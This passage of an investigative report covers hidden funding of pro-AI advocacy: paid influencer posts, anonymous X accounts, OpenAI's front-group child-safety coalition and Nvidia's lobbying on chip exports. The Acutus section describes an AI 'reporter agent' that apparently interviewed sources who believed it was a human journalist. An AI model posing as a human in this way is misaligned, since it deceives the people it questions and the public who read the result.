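The sample text doesn't mention preemption, which was Build American AI's main aim when Axios reported its launch. A parent made anxious about China might later be more receptive to preemption, but the text doesn't explain how a state AI law would help China. The link between children's data and the AI race is also loose, because whether a Chinese company gets a family's data depends mostly on which apps the family uses. A privacy law would address that more directly than winning the race would.

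According to a briefing document that Build American AI gave to creators, the campaign had concentrated on "left-leaning female lifestyle and family" accounts. The group now wanted to add left-leaning political commentators, business and technology figures, and male lifestyle influencers. Many of these creators' followers would probably have distrusted the campaign's real source. One of the parent network's largest donors had also given heavily to Trump's super PAC, and Nathan Leamer, who runs Build American AI, used to be a vice president at the Republican consultancy Targeted Victory, as Transformer reported. Reaching these followers through left-leaning creators had an obvious advantage, though the briefing document doesn't give it as the reason for using them.

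### What viewers could see

Linke and Madson both labelled their posts as advertisements, but neither said who the advertiser was or that the posts were part of a Build American AI campaign. The Tech Oversight Project called the posts "undisclosed influencer ads", which obscures the fact that viewers could tell somebody had paid for them, though not who.

The ad label on these posts could even have misled people. When a mother explains how AI keeps her organised and marks the video as an ad, viewers would naturally assume that a company is selling an app. Few would have guessed that the advertiser was a political group whose backers wanted Congress to override state AI laws. Adding the words "Build American AI" would have corrected that impression, though Lesenyie's experiments suggest it might not have made the message much less persuasive.

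US law probably did not require the creators to say more, since the posts did not support a candidate or sell a product. TikTok's ban on paid political content gave creators there another reason to leave out the sponsor's name.

The sample text about China comes from an offer made to Lorenz. The lines she quoted from Linke's and Madson's published videos praise American AI without mentioning China. Several other creators confirmed to Lorenz that they had received similar approaches, but it is unknown how many accepted or whether anyone read out the script as written. Build American AI was clearly willing to pay for race framing, but there is no reliable figure for how much it bought.

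### The sponsor's argument

Leamer, the group's director, makes the same case under his own name. In a New York Post interview reposted on bubbles.town, he said that people pushing "AI doomerism" had no regard for the consequences, chiefly that "America will fall behind in the global AI race". The creators' script was a simplified version of this argument, and there is no sign that Build American AI was paying for claims it did not believe.

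That is a fair answer to anyone who calls the campaign cynical, but it doesn't explain why viewers of a paid post shouldn't know that the message was Leamer's. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in April that AI safety groups were signing up creators too, but that doesn't explain it either.

### Why the evidence is unusually good

Most claims about paid political posts rest on inference. In January 2026, about a dozen conservative accounts suddenly attacked a bill on chip exports, and eight of them used some version of the argument that America must win the AI race. Model Republic, a publication of the watchdog group The Midas Project, reported in *Right-wing pundits suddenly hate an AI bill* that two of the posts contained the same odd typo, a lowercase L in place of the capital I in "AI". This suggests copying from a shared text, but it doesn't show that anyone was paid. The article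 acknowledged that an ideological circle might simply have passed talking points around.

In the SM4 case, the agency named its client, explained what the client wanted and discussed a price. The client's own documents contain the wording and the intended audience, so linking the client to the campaign doesn't require comparing typos. American Edge's advertisements had made a similar argument, but anyone who looked up that group could find Facebook's name on its website. Among the AI cases, the SM4 campaign is the clearest example of a group offering money for posts that made the race argument but did not name the group.

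The discovery was also lucky, because an agency looking for creators happened to approach a reporter who specialises in such deals. Similar campaigns could easily have gone unnoticed, though one accidental find can't show how many there were. Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* later examined posts probably arranged by another agency, Urban Legend. It found one that was disclosed as an advertisement and mentioned Build American AI directly, so at least one arrangement evidently allowed a creator to name the group.

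### Reach and effect

Madson's follower count, 412,000, is a poor measure of how many people saw her video. Many followers never see a given post, and a successful post can reach many people who don't follow the account.

Build American AI's ordinary advertising is much easier to measure. The group has boasted of more than 500,000 "grassroots" supporters. Transformer used data from Google and Meta to show that the ads that recruited them had drawn 10 million to 12 million views by early March and cost $500,000 to $600,000. That is about 4 to 6 cents a view, and a little over $1 per supporter. The supporters were apparently real people who chose to sign up, unlike the names that the broadband industry's contractors copied from stolen records. But a legislator who heard only the number of supporters would not know how much advertising it took to recruit them.

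At those rates, $5,000 would buy roughly 80,000 to 120,000 views, so a TikTok video at that price would need about as many views to match the cost per view of an ordinary advertisement. Each view of the video might still be worth more, because viewers trust a creator they have followed for years. Outsiders can't make this comparison for the actual campaign, because the data Google and Meta publish on the political advertisements they sell doesn't include fees paid to creators through an agency.

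The effect on opinion is even harder to judge. The Boston University experiment with ExxonMobil's algae article makes it plausible that a single video by a well-liked parent could change some minds, but nobody has run a similar test on these videos.

Broader public opinion did not move in the industry's favour. Fortune (2026) cites three polling and tracking organisations that dated the shift to majority opposition to data centres to February and March 2026, just before Linke's and Madson's posts. In October, Hashim and Irwin (2026) wrote in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that voters wanted AI regulation. This rules out a dramatic success for the campaign but not a small one, since people who oppose a nearby data centre can still become more worried about China after watching a video.

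### "Doomers are dumb" and "John Doomer"

After the WIRED article, Lorenz and Tyler Johnston of The Midas Project investigated two anonymous X accounts. "Doomers are dumb" mocked people who worry about AI, and "John Doomer" posed as one of them. According to Obsolete, Lorenz and Johnston connected both accounts to Build American AI.

John Doomer's posts were often menacing. One, a response to a warning about AI, showed an assault rifle with the words "we don't call 911". It appeared two weeks before an attack on OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. People associated with Leading the Future later blamed such inflammatory language for attacks on him. Other posts read more like parody. The account compared Altman to a caterpillar that wears the body parts of its victims, and boasted of mailing dryer lint to technology companies to clog their data centres' cooling systems.

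If Build American AI was behind John Doomer, this was a worse deception than the creators' posts. Linke and Madson spoke as themselves, while John Doomer would be an invented opponent whose threats made real critics of AI look dangerous. Published accounts differ on how strong the connection is. The Tech Oversight Project's *Leading the Future Funding False-Flag Calls for Violence, Zombie Preemption Reemerges* states in its headline that the super PAC was funding the posts, but its text makes the weaker claim that the accounts were tied to "people connected to" the super PAC.

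The Tech Oversight Project adds that almost the only people amplifying the material were affiliates of Leading the Future, including its co-leader Josh Vlasto and the OpenAI executive Jason Kwon. That is embarrassing, since some of the memes used pictures of people with Down syndrome to mock the industry's critics. But sharing a post doesn't show who wrote it, and a small account may get most of its audience from a few people who enjoy it. A link to individuals also doesn't show that the organisation paid for the accounts or knew about them. An invoice or a contract would settle the matter, as SM4's documents did for the creators.

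Johnston also documented pornographic bot accounts, named Melanie, that boosted posts from organisations backed by the super PAC. This evidence is even weaker, because anyone can buy such a boost and some bots promote political posts just to look active.

OpenAI has distanced itself from all of this. Its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, told reporters "That's not OpenAI" some weeks before the report on the accounts. The company did not answer Obsolete's questions about the network in September. In another dispute that spring, over a contractor's use of AI "journalists", Leading the Future said that a vendor had acted without its knowledge and that it had ended the relationship. A contractor may also have run the X accounts on its own initiative. When a campaign works through several layers of vendors, it can easily offer that explanation, and outsiders will have difficulty checking it.

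### The September backlash

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher formerly at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic and warned publicly that the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The post drew more than 100 million views on X in a day. Critics soon alleged that a paid campaign was behind its success. Obsolete replied that no astroturfing operation could produce such numbers, because otherwise the AI industry would have a better image. That is a good argument that money alone didn't make the post popular, but it doesn't rule out that organised groups helped to spread it.

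A wave of attacks on AI safety advocates followed. *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026), an analysis for Model Republic, describes long threads "exposing" former employees and organisations, and tabloid articles that appeared to have been planted. The attackers accused safety advocates of running a paid campaign themselves, variously to promote left-wing politics or to entrench OpenAI and Anthropic.

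Johnston concluded that industry insiders and political groups were "to a large extent" the ones promoting this story, which leaves room for critics with no ties to the industry. Their independence is hard to confirm because most payments to creators leave no public trace, but treating every hostile post as paid would repeat the attackers' own mistake. Johnston also accepted that well-funded groups were working hard to publicise AI's risks and deserved scepticism too.

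The analysis is better evidence of who amplified the attacks than of who paid for them. An investor who criticises safety advocates under his own name has an interest that readers can look up, so his posts are not undisclosed advocacy even if thousands of people repeat them. Proving secret payment would require a record like the one SM4 gave Lorenz. The signs Johnston describes, such as articles that look planted, are suggestive at most.

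Johnston wrote that the attackers' arguments had won over several politicians and the White House. *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the Trump administration joined the attacks that month, accusing effective altruism of promoting "doom". Effective altruism is a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, and many of its members worry about AI. Critics called the accusation a distraction from growing public concern. The White House may not have needed persuading, though, because David Sacks had been defending the repeal of Biden's AI order since January 2025, long before Coxon resigned.

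### Innovation Council Action

Sacks also has ties to a newer pro-AI dark-money group, Innovation Council Action. It launched at the end of March 2026 under Taylor Budowich, a former White House deputy chief of staff, and said it would spend $100 million promoting President Trump's AI agenda. Sacks publicly welcomed it and predicted that it would "play a critical role". Transformer's *What’s happened to MAGA’s $100m AI push?* later found a defunct political committee and a YouTube video that had flopped, so the $100 million remains an unconfirmed pledge.

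Model Republic's November study of Urban Legend found that some of the influencer campaigns it examined shared connections with Innovation Council Action. These campaigns included posts attacking "AI doomers" and others defending chip sales to China, and most did not mention a sponsor. Model Republic said the influencers were likely paid, but the shared connections do not prove that Innovation Council Action commissioned the posts.

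Hashim (2026), in *Innovation Council’s directors include execs at David Sacks’ VC firm*, found a Utah company filing that lists three directors for the group, not including Budowich. Mark Woolway is the president of Craft Ventures, the investment firm that Sacks founded, and Brian Murray is its chief operating officer. The third, Chris Applegate, appears to be a political fundraiser close to Vice President JD Vance.

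Anyone who read Sacks's statement in March would have taken it for a presidential adviser's praise of an outside organisation. If his colleagues were already directors, readers needed to know that to judge the endorsement. The filing doesn't identify the group's donors.

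## News media and a child-safety coalition linked to AI companies

The Wire by Acutus, a news site with apparent ties to the same political network as Build American AI, seems to have had no reporters. It launched on December 29, 2025, and published 94 full-length articles in less than four months, on subjects from AI policy to pharmacy reform. The site described its work as "independent reporting", but none of the articles carried a byline, and it named no editors or owner.

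Few people had noticed Acutus when, in April 2026, someone using the name Michael Chen emailed Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode to ask for comment on an AI bill in Tennessee. The email gave the planned article's full title, used loaded language and offered only a written interview. Web searches turned up no Acutus reporter of that name, and Calvin forwarded the email to Tyler Johnston of The Midas Project.

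### How the site produced its articles

In *The reporters at this news site are AI bots*, Johnston inferred how Acutus operated from code the site sends to every visitor's browser, which included the forms its operators used. To start an article, an operator creates a "topic", with one field for "AI Background Context" and another for questions that an "AI interviewer" should ask. The "Generate Story Draft" button produces the text, and "Regenerate" produces another version. Other AI tools extract quotes from research notes, check the grammar and review the draft for problems such as inaccurate quotes. A person apparently decides what to do about each problem and then publishes the article.

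The site also exposed a database with a production record for each article, which shows how the software was used, not just what it could do. In 42 of the 94 records, the automated review ended with the status "needs_revision" and the operators published the article anyway. They typically took 44 seconds between the first flagged problem and the last, and another 10 seconds to publish. That is too little time to look into a doubtful fact, though somebody could have read the article carefully before starting on the first problem. Some records also kept a draft's earlier wording in a field named "aiOriginalText", which suggests that AI wrote it.

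The interviews were more deceptive than the drafts because the people who answered thought they were dealing with a journalist. Joseph Fuller, a Harvard Business School professor, wrote on LinkedIn that he was pleased to share his thoughts with Acutus, which he described as the work of "a number of independent journalists". He had probably been answering a program, since the code refers to a "reporter agent" that uploads completed interviews. Many other quotes seem to have come from existing web pages. Some articles quoted unnamed Republicans "close to Senate leadership", and Johnston suspects the operators typed those quotes in themselves.

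One Acutus article put pressure on the business of John Sherman, an AI safety advocate who had suggested on his podcast that people would burn down data centres if they understood AI's risks. The article named the clients of his video production firm, which is unrelated to the podcast, and reported that Acutus had asked each of them whether they would keep working with him. Sherman could lose clients because of these questions even if nobody read the article.

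### What the AI detector adds

Johnston also ran all 94 articles through Pangram, a program that estimates whether AI wrote a text. It classified 69% as fully AI-generated, 28% as partly AI-generated, and the other three articles as human-written. Johnston relied on Pangram's claim that it almost never mistakes human writing for AI. Even if it made that mistake with one human article in 20, it would flag only about five of the 94 if people had written them all, far fewer than the 91 it flagged.

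That calculation assumes that the mistakes are independent. A detector that misclassified one formulaic house style could misclassify a whole site, although the code makes this unlikely at Acutus. Pangram also can't show who paid for an article or how much of its substance came from a person. It could label an article fully AI-generated whether the operator supplied a detailed argument or only a headline. Johnston raised the possibility that OpenAI's own models had written the articles, which would have broken the company's rules against using them for political campaigning, but he had no direct evidence of which model the site used.

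### From Acutus to Leading the Future

Johnston found only four posts on X that linked to Acutus. Patrick Hynes, the president of the Republican public relations firm Novus Public Affairs, had written or shared two of them. Hynes is based in New Hampshire, whose politics the site covered surprisingly often. In January 2026, Acutus attacked pharmacy benefit managers, the companies that manage drug coverage for insurers, 10 days before President Trump signed a law reforming them. PhRMA, the drug manufacturers' trade group, is a Novus client and had lobbied for the law. The article quoted nobody from PhRMA, but "PhRMA statements" appeared among the sources in the site's internal log. Another article quoted Hynes as an outside source.

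Novus therefore probably ran the site or supplied much of its material. The evidence linking the site to Leading the Future is weaker. Novus lists Targeted Victory as a client, and Targeted Victory's head, Zac Moffatt, also helps to run Leading the Future. About 15% of the articles dealt with AI. These criticised Anthropic and states that regulate AI, and blamed the rhetoric of journalists and activists for violence against OpenAI, much as people linked to Leading the Future were doing. But Targeted Victory has other clients, and Novus could have been working on something else for it. Landymore, in *AI Agents Linked to OpenAI Are Pretending to Be Human Journalists*, called the links "circumstantial yet eyebrow-raising", a fair description of the evidence Johnston had.

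Leading the Future then said that a vendor had used the site without its knowledge and that it had dismissed the vendor. This statement is better evidence of a connection than anything in the code, because the network had no reason to invent one. It does not establish whether the network's money paid for particular articles or whether anyone there approved them. The network's claim not to have known would be easy to believe if the vendor was a distant subcontractor, but much harder if it was Targeted Victory, since Moffatt is in charge of both organisations. Election filings are unlikely to settle the question because they seldom name subcontractors.

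Johnston's headline called Leading the Future "OpenAI's super PAC", which overstates the connection. He connects it to OpenAI only through Greg Brockman's donations and Chris Lehane's part in setting up the network, and neither shows that the company knew about Acutus. OpenAI did not answer Landymore's questions. Plagiarism Today's *AI-Generated News Site Tied to PR Firm* reports that OpenAI later distanced itself from the site, as did Leading the Future.

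Acutus probably served several interests, including the AI industry. Johnston judged that more than a third of its articles read like paid advocacy, and these also favoured drug makers, cryptocurrency companies, the natural gas industry and several Republican Senate campaigns. He does not list competition with China among the site's AI themes, so Acutus is poor evidence that hidden funders were spreading the AI race argument.

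Acutus probably didn't persuade many people. According to Plagiarism Today, the site had almost no traffic and published nothing new after Johnston exposed it. Its operators may have had other audiences in mind. They let any publisher reprint the site's articles and added files that help AI models find and read them. A chatbot could have passed the articles' content on to people who had never heard of the site, but nobody has shown that this happened. Such sites are easy to make. NewsGuard was tracking more than 3,700 AI-generated spam news sites by the time Plagiarism Today wrote about Acutus, up from 277 in June 2023.

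### The child-safety coalition

OpenAI funded the Parents & Kids Safe AI Coalition, a California political committee that grew out of a dispute over chatbots and children. In 2025 California legislators passed AB 1064, which would have stopped companies from offering children a companion chatbot that might foreseeably encourage self-harm or engage in sexually explicit conversation. KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot* reports that OpenAI's lobbyists opposed the bill. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that October.

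Common Sense Media, the children's advocacy group behind the bill, then proposed a ballot measure, and OpenAI proposed a competing one. On January 9, 2026, Common Sense Media (2026) announced that the two had agreed on a single measure, the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. The measure would require companies to estimate users' ages, stop targeting advertisements at children and submit to independent audits. Axios' *OpenAI and kids' safety advocates team up on California ballot measure* (2026) reported that the joint version dropped a provision in Common Sense Media's original that would have let people sue companies that broke the rules, and left enforcement to the state attorney general.

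OpenAI publicly supported the measure from the beginning and had pledged $10 million to promote it, but many of the groups the coalition approached did not know that OpenAI was behind the coalition. The San Francisco Standard broke the story on April 1. Gizmodo's *Group Pushing Age Verification Requirements for AI Turns Out to Be Sneakily* summarises the Standard's findings that OpenAI was the coalition's only funder and that neither the coalition's messages to child-safety groups nor its website made this clear.

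Zukas (2026), in *OpenAI Built a Child Safety Coalition Around Rules It Stands to Profit*, relays more of the Standard's reporting. Three OpenAI lawyers formed the committee on January 8, the day before the joint announcement. Emails to child-safety groups in February described the initiative as "sponsored by Common Sense" and named OpenAI only in the legally required small print of an attached flyer. By March, the small print no longer appeared.

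The coalition's request had also changed. Critics thought the ballot measure protected children too little, and its sponsors put it on hold. In March EPIC (2026) joined other groups in asking OpenAI to withdraw it completely, partly because it would limit families' ability to sue. At least seven families were already suing OpenAI over suicides and psychiatric hospitalisations linked to ChatGPT, so the company had a direct interest in that provision. By then the coalition's consultants were asking groups to endorse general principles on AI and child safety, which the Standard considered vague and mostly uncontroversial. A group could easily agree with them and still not want to help OpenAI.

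The coalition launched publicly on March 17 with 14 member organisations. Two resigned after learning about OpenAI's role, and a third learned of it only when the Standard called. One nonprofit leader told the newspaper that the discovery had left "a very grimy feeling", and called the emails "pretty misleading" but did not call them lies. Josh Golin, who runs the children's advocacy group Fairplay, found out before joining and declined. Wilkins quotes him in *Nonprofit Research Groups Disturbed to Learn That OpenAI Has Secretly Been Funding* as saying that he did not want OpenAI "to write their own rules" on children.

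Tom Lyon, a University of Michigan professor who studies corporate influence, told the Standard that the coalition's website fitted the "classic definition of astroturfing". "Front group" is a more exact term, because the member organisations and their concern for children were genuine. A legislator who saw the list of members would still have had no reason to think an AI company had assembled the coalition.

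OpenAI did not respond when Gizmodo asked about the coalition. The groups that received the March emails had no obvious reason to connect the request with OpenAI's support for the ballot measure, because the request was new and came from an organisation with a separate name. This weakens OpenAI's best defence, which is that anyone could have read about that support in January.

Gizmodo and Zukas also suggest that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, could profit personally. He chairs the company behind World ID, which offers age verification and could gain customers from a law requiring age checks. Neither article provides evidence that this influenced OpenAI, whose interest in avoiding lawsuits is a simpler explanation. Zukas was writing for a company that sells VPNs, which people can use to get around age checks, so that company also has a commercial interest.

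### The law that followed

After the ballot measure stalled, the Legislature took up two parallel bills, SB 1119 and AB 2023. Both were meant to build on the measure's framework, according to *SB 1119* (2026), an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for a July 1 hearing. OpenAI therefore probably influenced the law, but it had negotiated that framework openly with Common Sense Media.

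There is little sign that the coalition contributed anything to SB 1119. The committee's list of supporters includes Common Sense Media but neither OpenAI nor the coalition, and the state Senate had already passed the bill 39 to 0. Coalition emails had named some Assembly members' offices as collaborators, but those members told the Standard that they had not discussed any bill with the coalition.

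Legislators departed from the terms OpenAI had agreed to in January on the most disputed point, the right to sue. The July version of SB 1119 let children who suffered actual harm, or their parents, sue for damages. OpenAI (2026) wrote to Newsom on August 28 to support the bill, listing provisions it liked, such as age checks and audits, but leaving out the right to sue. It also cited its "leadership on the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act" without mentioning the coalition. Newsom signed the bill on September 10. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, reports that chatbot companies could face legal liability if they fail to act on a threat of self-harm.

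OpenAI still had reasons to be satisfied. The bill that Newsom vetoed in 2025 could have kept children from using some chatbots at all, whereas SB 1119 allows them to use chatbots with safeguards and time limits. The July version set default limits of one hour per conversation and two hours a day. In its letter, OpenAI praised the bill for preserving teenagers' access to AI tools. The California Chamber of Commerce and several technology trade associations opposed the July version unless legislators amended it, so OpenAI supported rules that much of its industry resisted. OpenAI used a front group to promote regulation on terms it could accept, whereas tobacco companies had used front groups to fight restrictions. OpenAI did not use the argument about China in this campaign.

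### Shows and publications that AI companies own

Companies can also buy or create media openly. In spring 2026 OpenAI bought TBPN, a technology talk show with a large following in Silicon Valley. Landymore suggested that the purchase could help OpenAI control its public image, and compared it to Palantir starting its own publication. Both companies may well get friendlier coverage this way, but viewers who know that OpenAI owns the show can take that into account. People who see only a short clip shared by someone else are less likely to know, just as sponsored articles often lose their labels on social media.

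Sponsoring a policy newsletter or conference isn't concealment either, as long as the organiser labels the sponsorship and identifies the real funder. The American Edge Project, by contrast, sponsored newsletters under a name that didn't reveal its link to Facebook.

### Researchers' company ties

Academic articles can be harder to judge than a company's talk show, because readers may see only a university's name. *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, published by 17 researchers in 2024, argued that risks should "meet a high evidentiary standard" before governments adopt policies that are hard to reverse. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) pointed out that five of the 17 had ties that the article did not disclose to companies that AI regulation might affect. One was Meta's vice president of AI research, and the others had co-founded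 technology companies, including Databricks, Together AI and World Labs.

A note added to the article in October 2024 acknowledged that "several authors have unlisted affiliations" and said the article reflected only their personal views. Casper and colleagues objected that the note still did not disclose the conflicts. They are right, since readers can't judge a conflict of interest without knowing which company is involved, and the note could have named the companies in one more sentence.

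The omission is much less serious than the tobacco industry's secret payments to scientists. Casper and colleagues do not allege that any company paid for the article or edited it, and they list no undisclosed ties for the other 12 authors. The five authors' company roles were also easy to find. The article called for incident reporting, monitoring and research into transparency requirements, so it was not just an argument for leaving companies alone.

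Casper and colleagues' larger worry is that demands for more evidence can delay regulation indefinitely. They set a doctor's 1965 testimony to Congress on tobacco beside a 2024 letter in which members of Congress opposed a California AI bill, and invite readers to guess which is which. The striking resemblance doesn't show that the later writers had the same motives or were wrong. Their stronger argument is that AI companies control much of the relevant evidence and can choose what to publish, so governments that wait for proof may never get it. They say governments should start with rules that make companies investigate and report risks. Someone who wants a high standard of proof for strict limits on AI could accept such rules.

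Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, also argued in 2024 that governments should wait for better evidence before writing new AI rules. Readers who knew his job could take his firm's investments into account, but they can't do the same for a professor whose company ties are undisclosed. Such ties are common, so a university affiliation is weak evidence of independence. Casper and colleagues cite research that found a large majority of academic computer scientists had at some point worked for large technology companies or received money from them.

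## Nvidia and chip exports to China

People on both sides of the dispute over selling Nvidia's chips to China say they want the United States to beat China in AI. Nvidia designs most of the chips that companies use to train advanced AI, and in 2025 it greatly expanded its lobbying to sell more of them to Chinese customers. Around the same time, hundreds of fake accounts and creators who had probably been paid took Nvidia's side without revealing who was behind them. Investigators have traced the operations that seem to have run these campaigns, but the clients remain unknown.

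### The race argument on both sides

Nvidia has argued that export controls could lead the United States to lose its dominance of the AI market, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA Spent Nearly A Million Dollars In Just 3 Months*. Chinese developers who can't buy American chips will look for others. Once they have written their software for a Chinese company's chips, they have less reason to switch back, and their money helps that company catch up. Supporters of the controls respond that every advanced chip Nvidia sells to Chinese developers reduces the American lead.

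The effect of export controls depends largely on how soon Chinese companies could make comparable chips themselves. If they are two years away, controls delay China only briefly and give Nvidia's future competitors a protected market. If they are ten years away, controls could preserve the American lead for most of that time.

Either policy would benefit some companies financially. *Nvidia comes out swinging as Congress weighs limits on China* put the company's possible sales of AI chips to China at up to $50 billion over the following year. Microsoft, which has endorsed one of the bills to restrict exports, buys Nvidia's chips for its data centres and would face less competition for them if fewer went abroad. Tight controls would also help Anthropic against its Chinese competitors. Because both sides have financial interests, pointing out one side's interest does not support the other side's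 policy.

Two bills brought the disagreement to Congress. The GAIN AI Act would have required Nvidia and its competitor AMD to offer their powerful AI chips to American customers before selling them in China or other countries under an arms embargo. The AI OVERWATCH Act, which the Florida Republican Brian Mast introduced in December 2025, would require the administration to notify Congress before approving exports of advanced chips to countries such as China, Iran and Russia, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation. Congress could then block the sale, much as it can with arms exports under a 1976 law.

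Neither bill would require AI developers to test their models or report accidents. The race argument in this dispute therefore affects who gets computing power more directly than it affects safety rules, though some people support chip controls because they fear catastrophic risks from AI.

### How the GAIN AI Act failed

Supporters of the GAIN AI Act wanted to relieve chip shortages in the United States and help American companies innovate, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chip Export Limits on Nvidia Gain Support Before Senate Vote* (2025). One supporter called it a "measured, technical, and time-sensitive solution" that would serve American buyers first and check that exports did not leave them waiting.

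On those terms, the bill might have cost Nvidia less in the short run than the $50 billion figure suggests. In a shortage, Nvidia could have sold the same chips to Americans, and otherwise the bill would mostly have delayed exports. Nvidia probably had a stronger reason to oppose it in the long run, because Chinese customers who had to wait behind every American buyer would find another supplier and stay with it.

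*Nvidia comes out swinging as Congress weighs limits on China* reported that Nvidia also presented the limits as the product of left-wing paranoia spread by "A.I. doomers", although Republicans had proposed them. This description of the bill was misleading, but Nvidia made the attack under its own name.

Supporters tried to attach the measure to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes, but lawmakers kept it out in early December 2025. Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Scores Lobbying Win as Congress Rejects Chip Export Bill* (2025) described the result as a massive lobbying victory. Nvidia did benefit, but it is unclear how much the lobbying mattered, because the Trump administration was already loosening restrictions on chip sales. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, met Trump that month to discuss export controls, and on January 14, 2026 Trump formally approved sales of the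 company's H200 chip to China. Republican leaders who knew what the president wanted had a reason to drop the measure even without lobbying. Huang may also have helped to persuade the president, but their conversations were private.

### Nvidia's lobbyists and its general counsel

Nvidia's lobbying spending rose from about $350,000 a year to more than $1.7 million in the first half of 2025, according to the legislative tracker Legis1, which also reported that the company had hired the lobbying firm BGR Government Affairs. Legis1 put Nvidia's spending at $1.9 million in the third quarter alone, while Congress was considering the GAIN AI Act. Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Fuels Tech’s $109 Million Lobbying Surge to Woo Trump* (2026) described other technology companies expanding their Washington teams too.

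Nvidia's own lobbying team reported spending $4.97 million in 2025, according to Pritchard (2026), in *NVIDIA's China Chip Lobbying, Checked Against the Public Filings*. That is about 0.01% of the $50 billion in possible Chinese sales, so even a small chance of changing the policy would have justified the expense.

CBS News' *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push for chip sales* (December 1, 2026) reported that Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, had helped run a lobbying effort worth nearly $10.5 million. Teter oversees Nvidia's government affairs team, according to Hindustan Times' *Jensen Huang's 'pitbull' lawyer ran $10 million lobbying campaign* (2026). He is also a longtime board member of the Semiconductor Industry Association, the chipmakers' trade group, and CBS found that he had helped direct its lobbying.

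Turner (2026) summarises the CBS report in *Brian Mast* and gives more of its figures. The association spent a record $1.8 million on lobbying in 2025, and Nvidia had 34 people on its lobbying staff, up from 4 in 2022. Together, the association and Nvidia's own team spent about $6.8 million, which leaves roughly $3.7 million of CBS's $10.5 million total unexplained. Pritchard could not find the remainder in the public filings. It may cover other years or organisations, but until CBS's calculation is clear, the total is less reliable than the two smaller figures.

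Teter's reported access may matter more than the spending. Three people with knowledge of his communications told CBS that he spoke several times a day to senior officials, including Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department enforces the export controls. Federal lobbying reports list the issues a company lobbied on and the agencies it lobbied, but not individual calls, so a reader of Nvidia's filings could not have discovered this.

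A former official of the trade association also told CBS that Teter had co-opted it to fight stricter controls. If so, government officials who thought they were hearing the whole industry's view were mainly hearing that of its most valuable member. This would still be a much milder problem than a front group, because the association names its members and other chipmakers also gain from exports. CBS did not name the people who made the accusation.

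According to a summary by Newsroom America, MIT Technology Review reported in November 2026 that Nvidia had privately told Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, that the chip-tracking requirements in his Chip Security Act were technically feasible. The bill was meant to help stop chip smuggling, and the chip industry opposed it. A company can consistently think that tracking is feasible but a bad idea, perhaps because foreign customers would distrust a chip that reports its location. But legislators who had heard only the industry's objections would have benefited from knowing what Nvidia's engineers thought.

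### The posts against the AI OVERWATCH Act

On January 15, 2026, the day after Trump approved the H200 sales, conservative accounts on X began attacking Mast's bill in similar language. Tyler Johnston of The Midas Project found about a dozen. Model Republic found shared wording beyond the talk of an AI race and the typing error that suggests copying. Seven wrote that the bill would "strip" Trump of power or control, four mentioned his authority as commander in chief, and three warned about Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader. Two used the phrase "Democrats and their Deep State partners".

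The shared phrase about winning the AI race is weak evidence, because thousands of people write about that. Naming Jeffries in an argument about chip exports is more unusual, so it is stronger evidence. Trump's decision had just put chip exports in the news, which makes the timing less suspicious, though few people had paid attention to this bill before.

Some of the posts also misdescribed the bill. One claimed that it had a long list of Democratic sponsors, but Mast and every co-sponsor were Republicans. Others said that it would help China get chips, but it would give Congress a way to block sales. The most defensible argument was that Trump needed to be able to offer or withhold chips in negotiations with China, and that a vote in Congress would take away that leverage. Someone who sincerely wanted to beat China could believe that argument and support sales that Mast thought would help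 China win.

Johnston looked for a possible organiser by comparing the accounts with earlier campaigns by Influenceable. The firm recruited young conservatives to promote politicians and films on social media without revealing the business relationship, according to The Texas Tribune (2023). In March 2025 a journalist revealed that Influenceable had been offering $1,000 or more for posts against a plan to stop people buying soda with food assistance, and had supplied the talking points. Six of the accounts that attacked Mast's bill had documented or apparent ties to the firm's past work. Brad Parscale's account had the closest ties, as his company is one of Influenceable's partners.

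Model Republic acknowledged that such ties don't show that Influenceable organised these posts. Popular conservative accounts often promote the same films and politicians. Laura Loomer, one of the best known of the twelve, has strongly denied taking money for posts. Two of the accounts had labelled earlier posts about a film as paid partnerships, which could mean they disclose payment when they receive it. But consumer law required those labels and probably would not have required one on a post about an export bill.

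Nobody has identified a payer, and there may not have been one. Nvidia did not respond to Johnston, but he asked on a Friday night and published the next day, so its silence is weak evidence either way. Huang had publicly opposed the bill that month, saying that the Commerce Department already enforced export controls and "one source in the government to enforce laws I think is plenty".

Mast went beyond the evidence when he told Huang on X, the day Johnston's article appeared, that "you and your paid minions" were fighting to sell chips to Chinese military companies, in which he included Alibaba and Tencent. Two days earlier, David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, had taken the other side by reposting one of the attacks on the bill with the word "Correct". Sacks may have meant only the post's argument about presidential authority, but his repost gave a White House endorsement to a misleading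 account of the bill, whether or not anyone had paid for the post.

### Urban Legend's tracked links

A second investigation, which The Midas Project published in November 2026, found much stronger evidence of payment. Philip Dowdell of Model Republic found that more than 80 creators on X had shared links that passed through a tracking system apparently run by Urban Legend, a right-wing influencer marketing firm. Dowdell could trace the route of the links directly instead of guessing from similar wording.

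A creator in one of these campaigns posts a shortened link that leads first to an address at mycreator.studio, which contains one code for the creator and another for the campaign. That site redirects the reader to the promoted article almost instantly, so most people would not notice it. Many websites count their own visitors' clicks, but here an intermediary was counting them, as it would need to do if it paid creators by the click.

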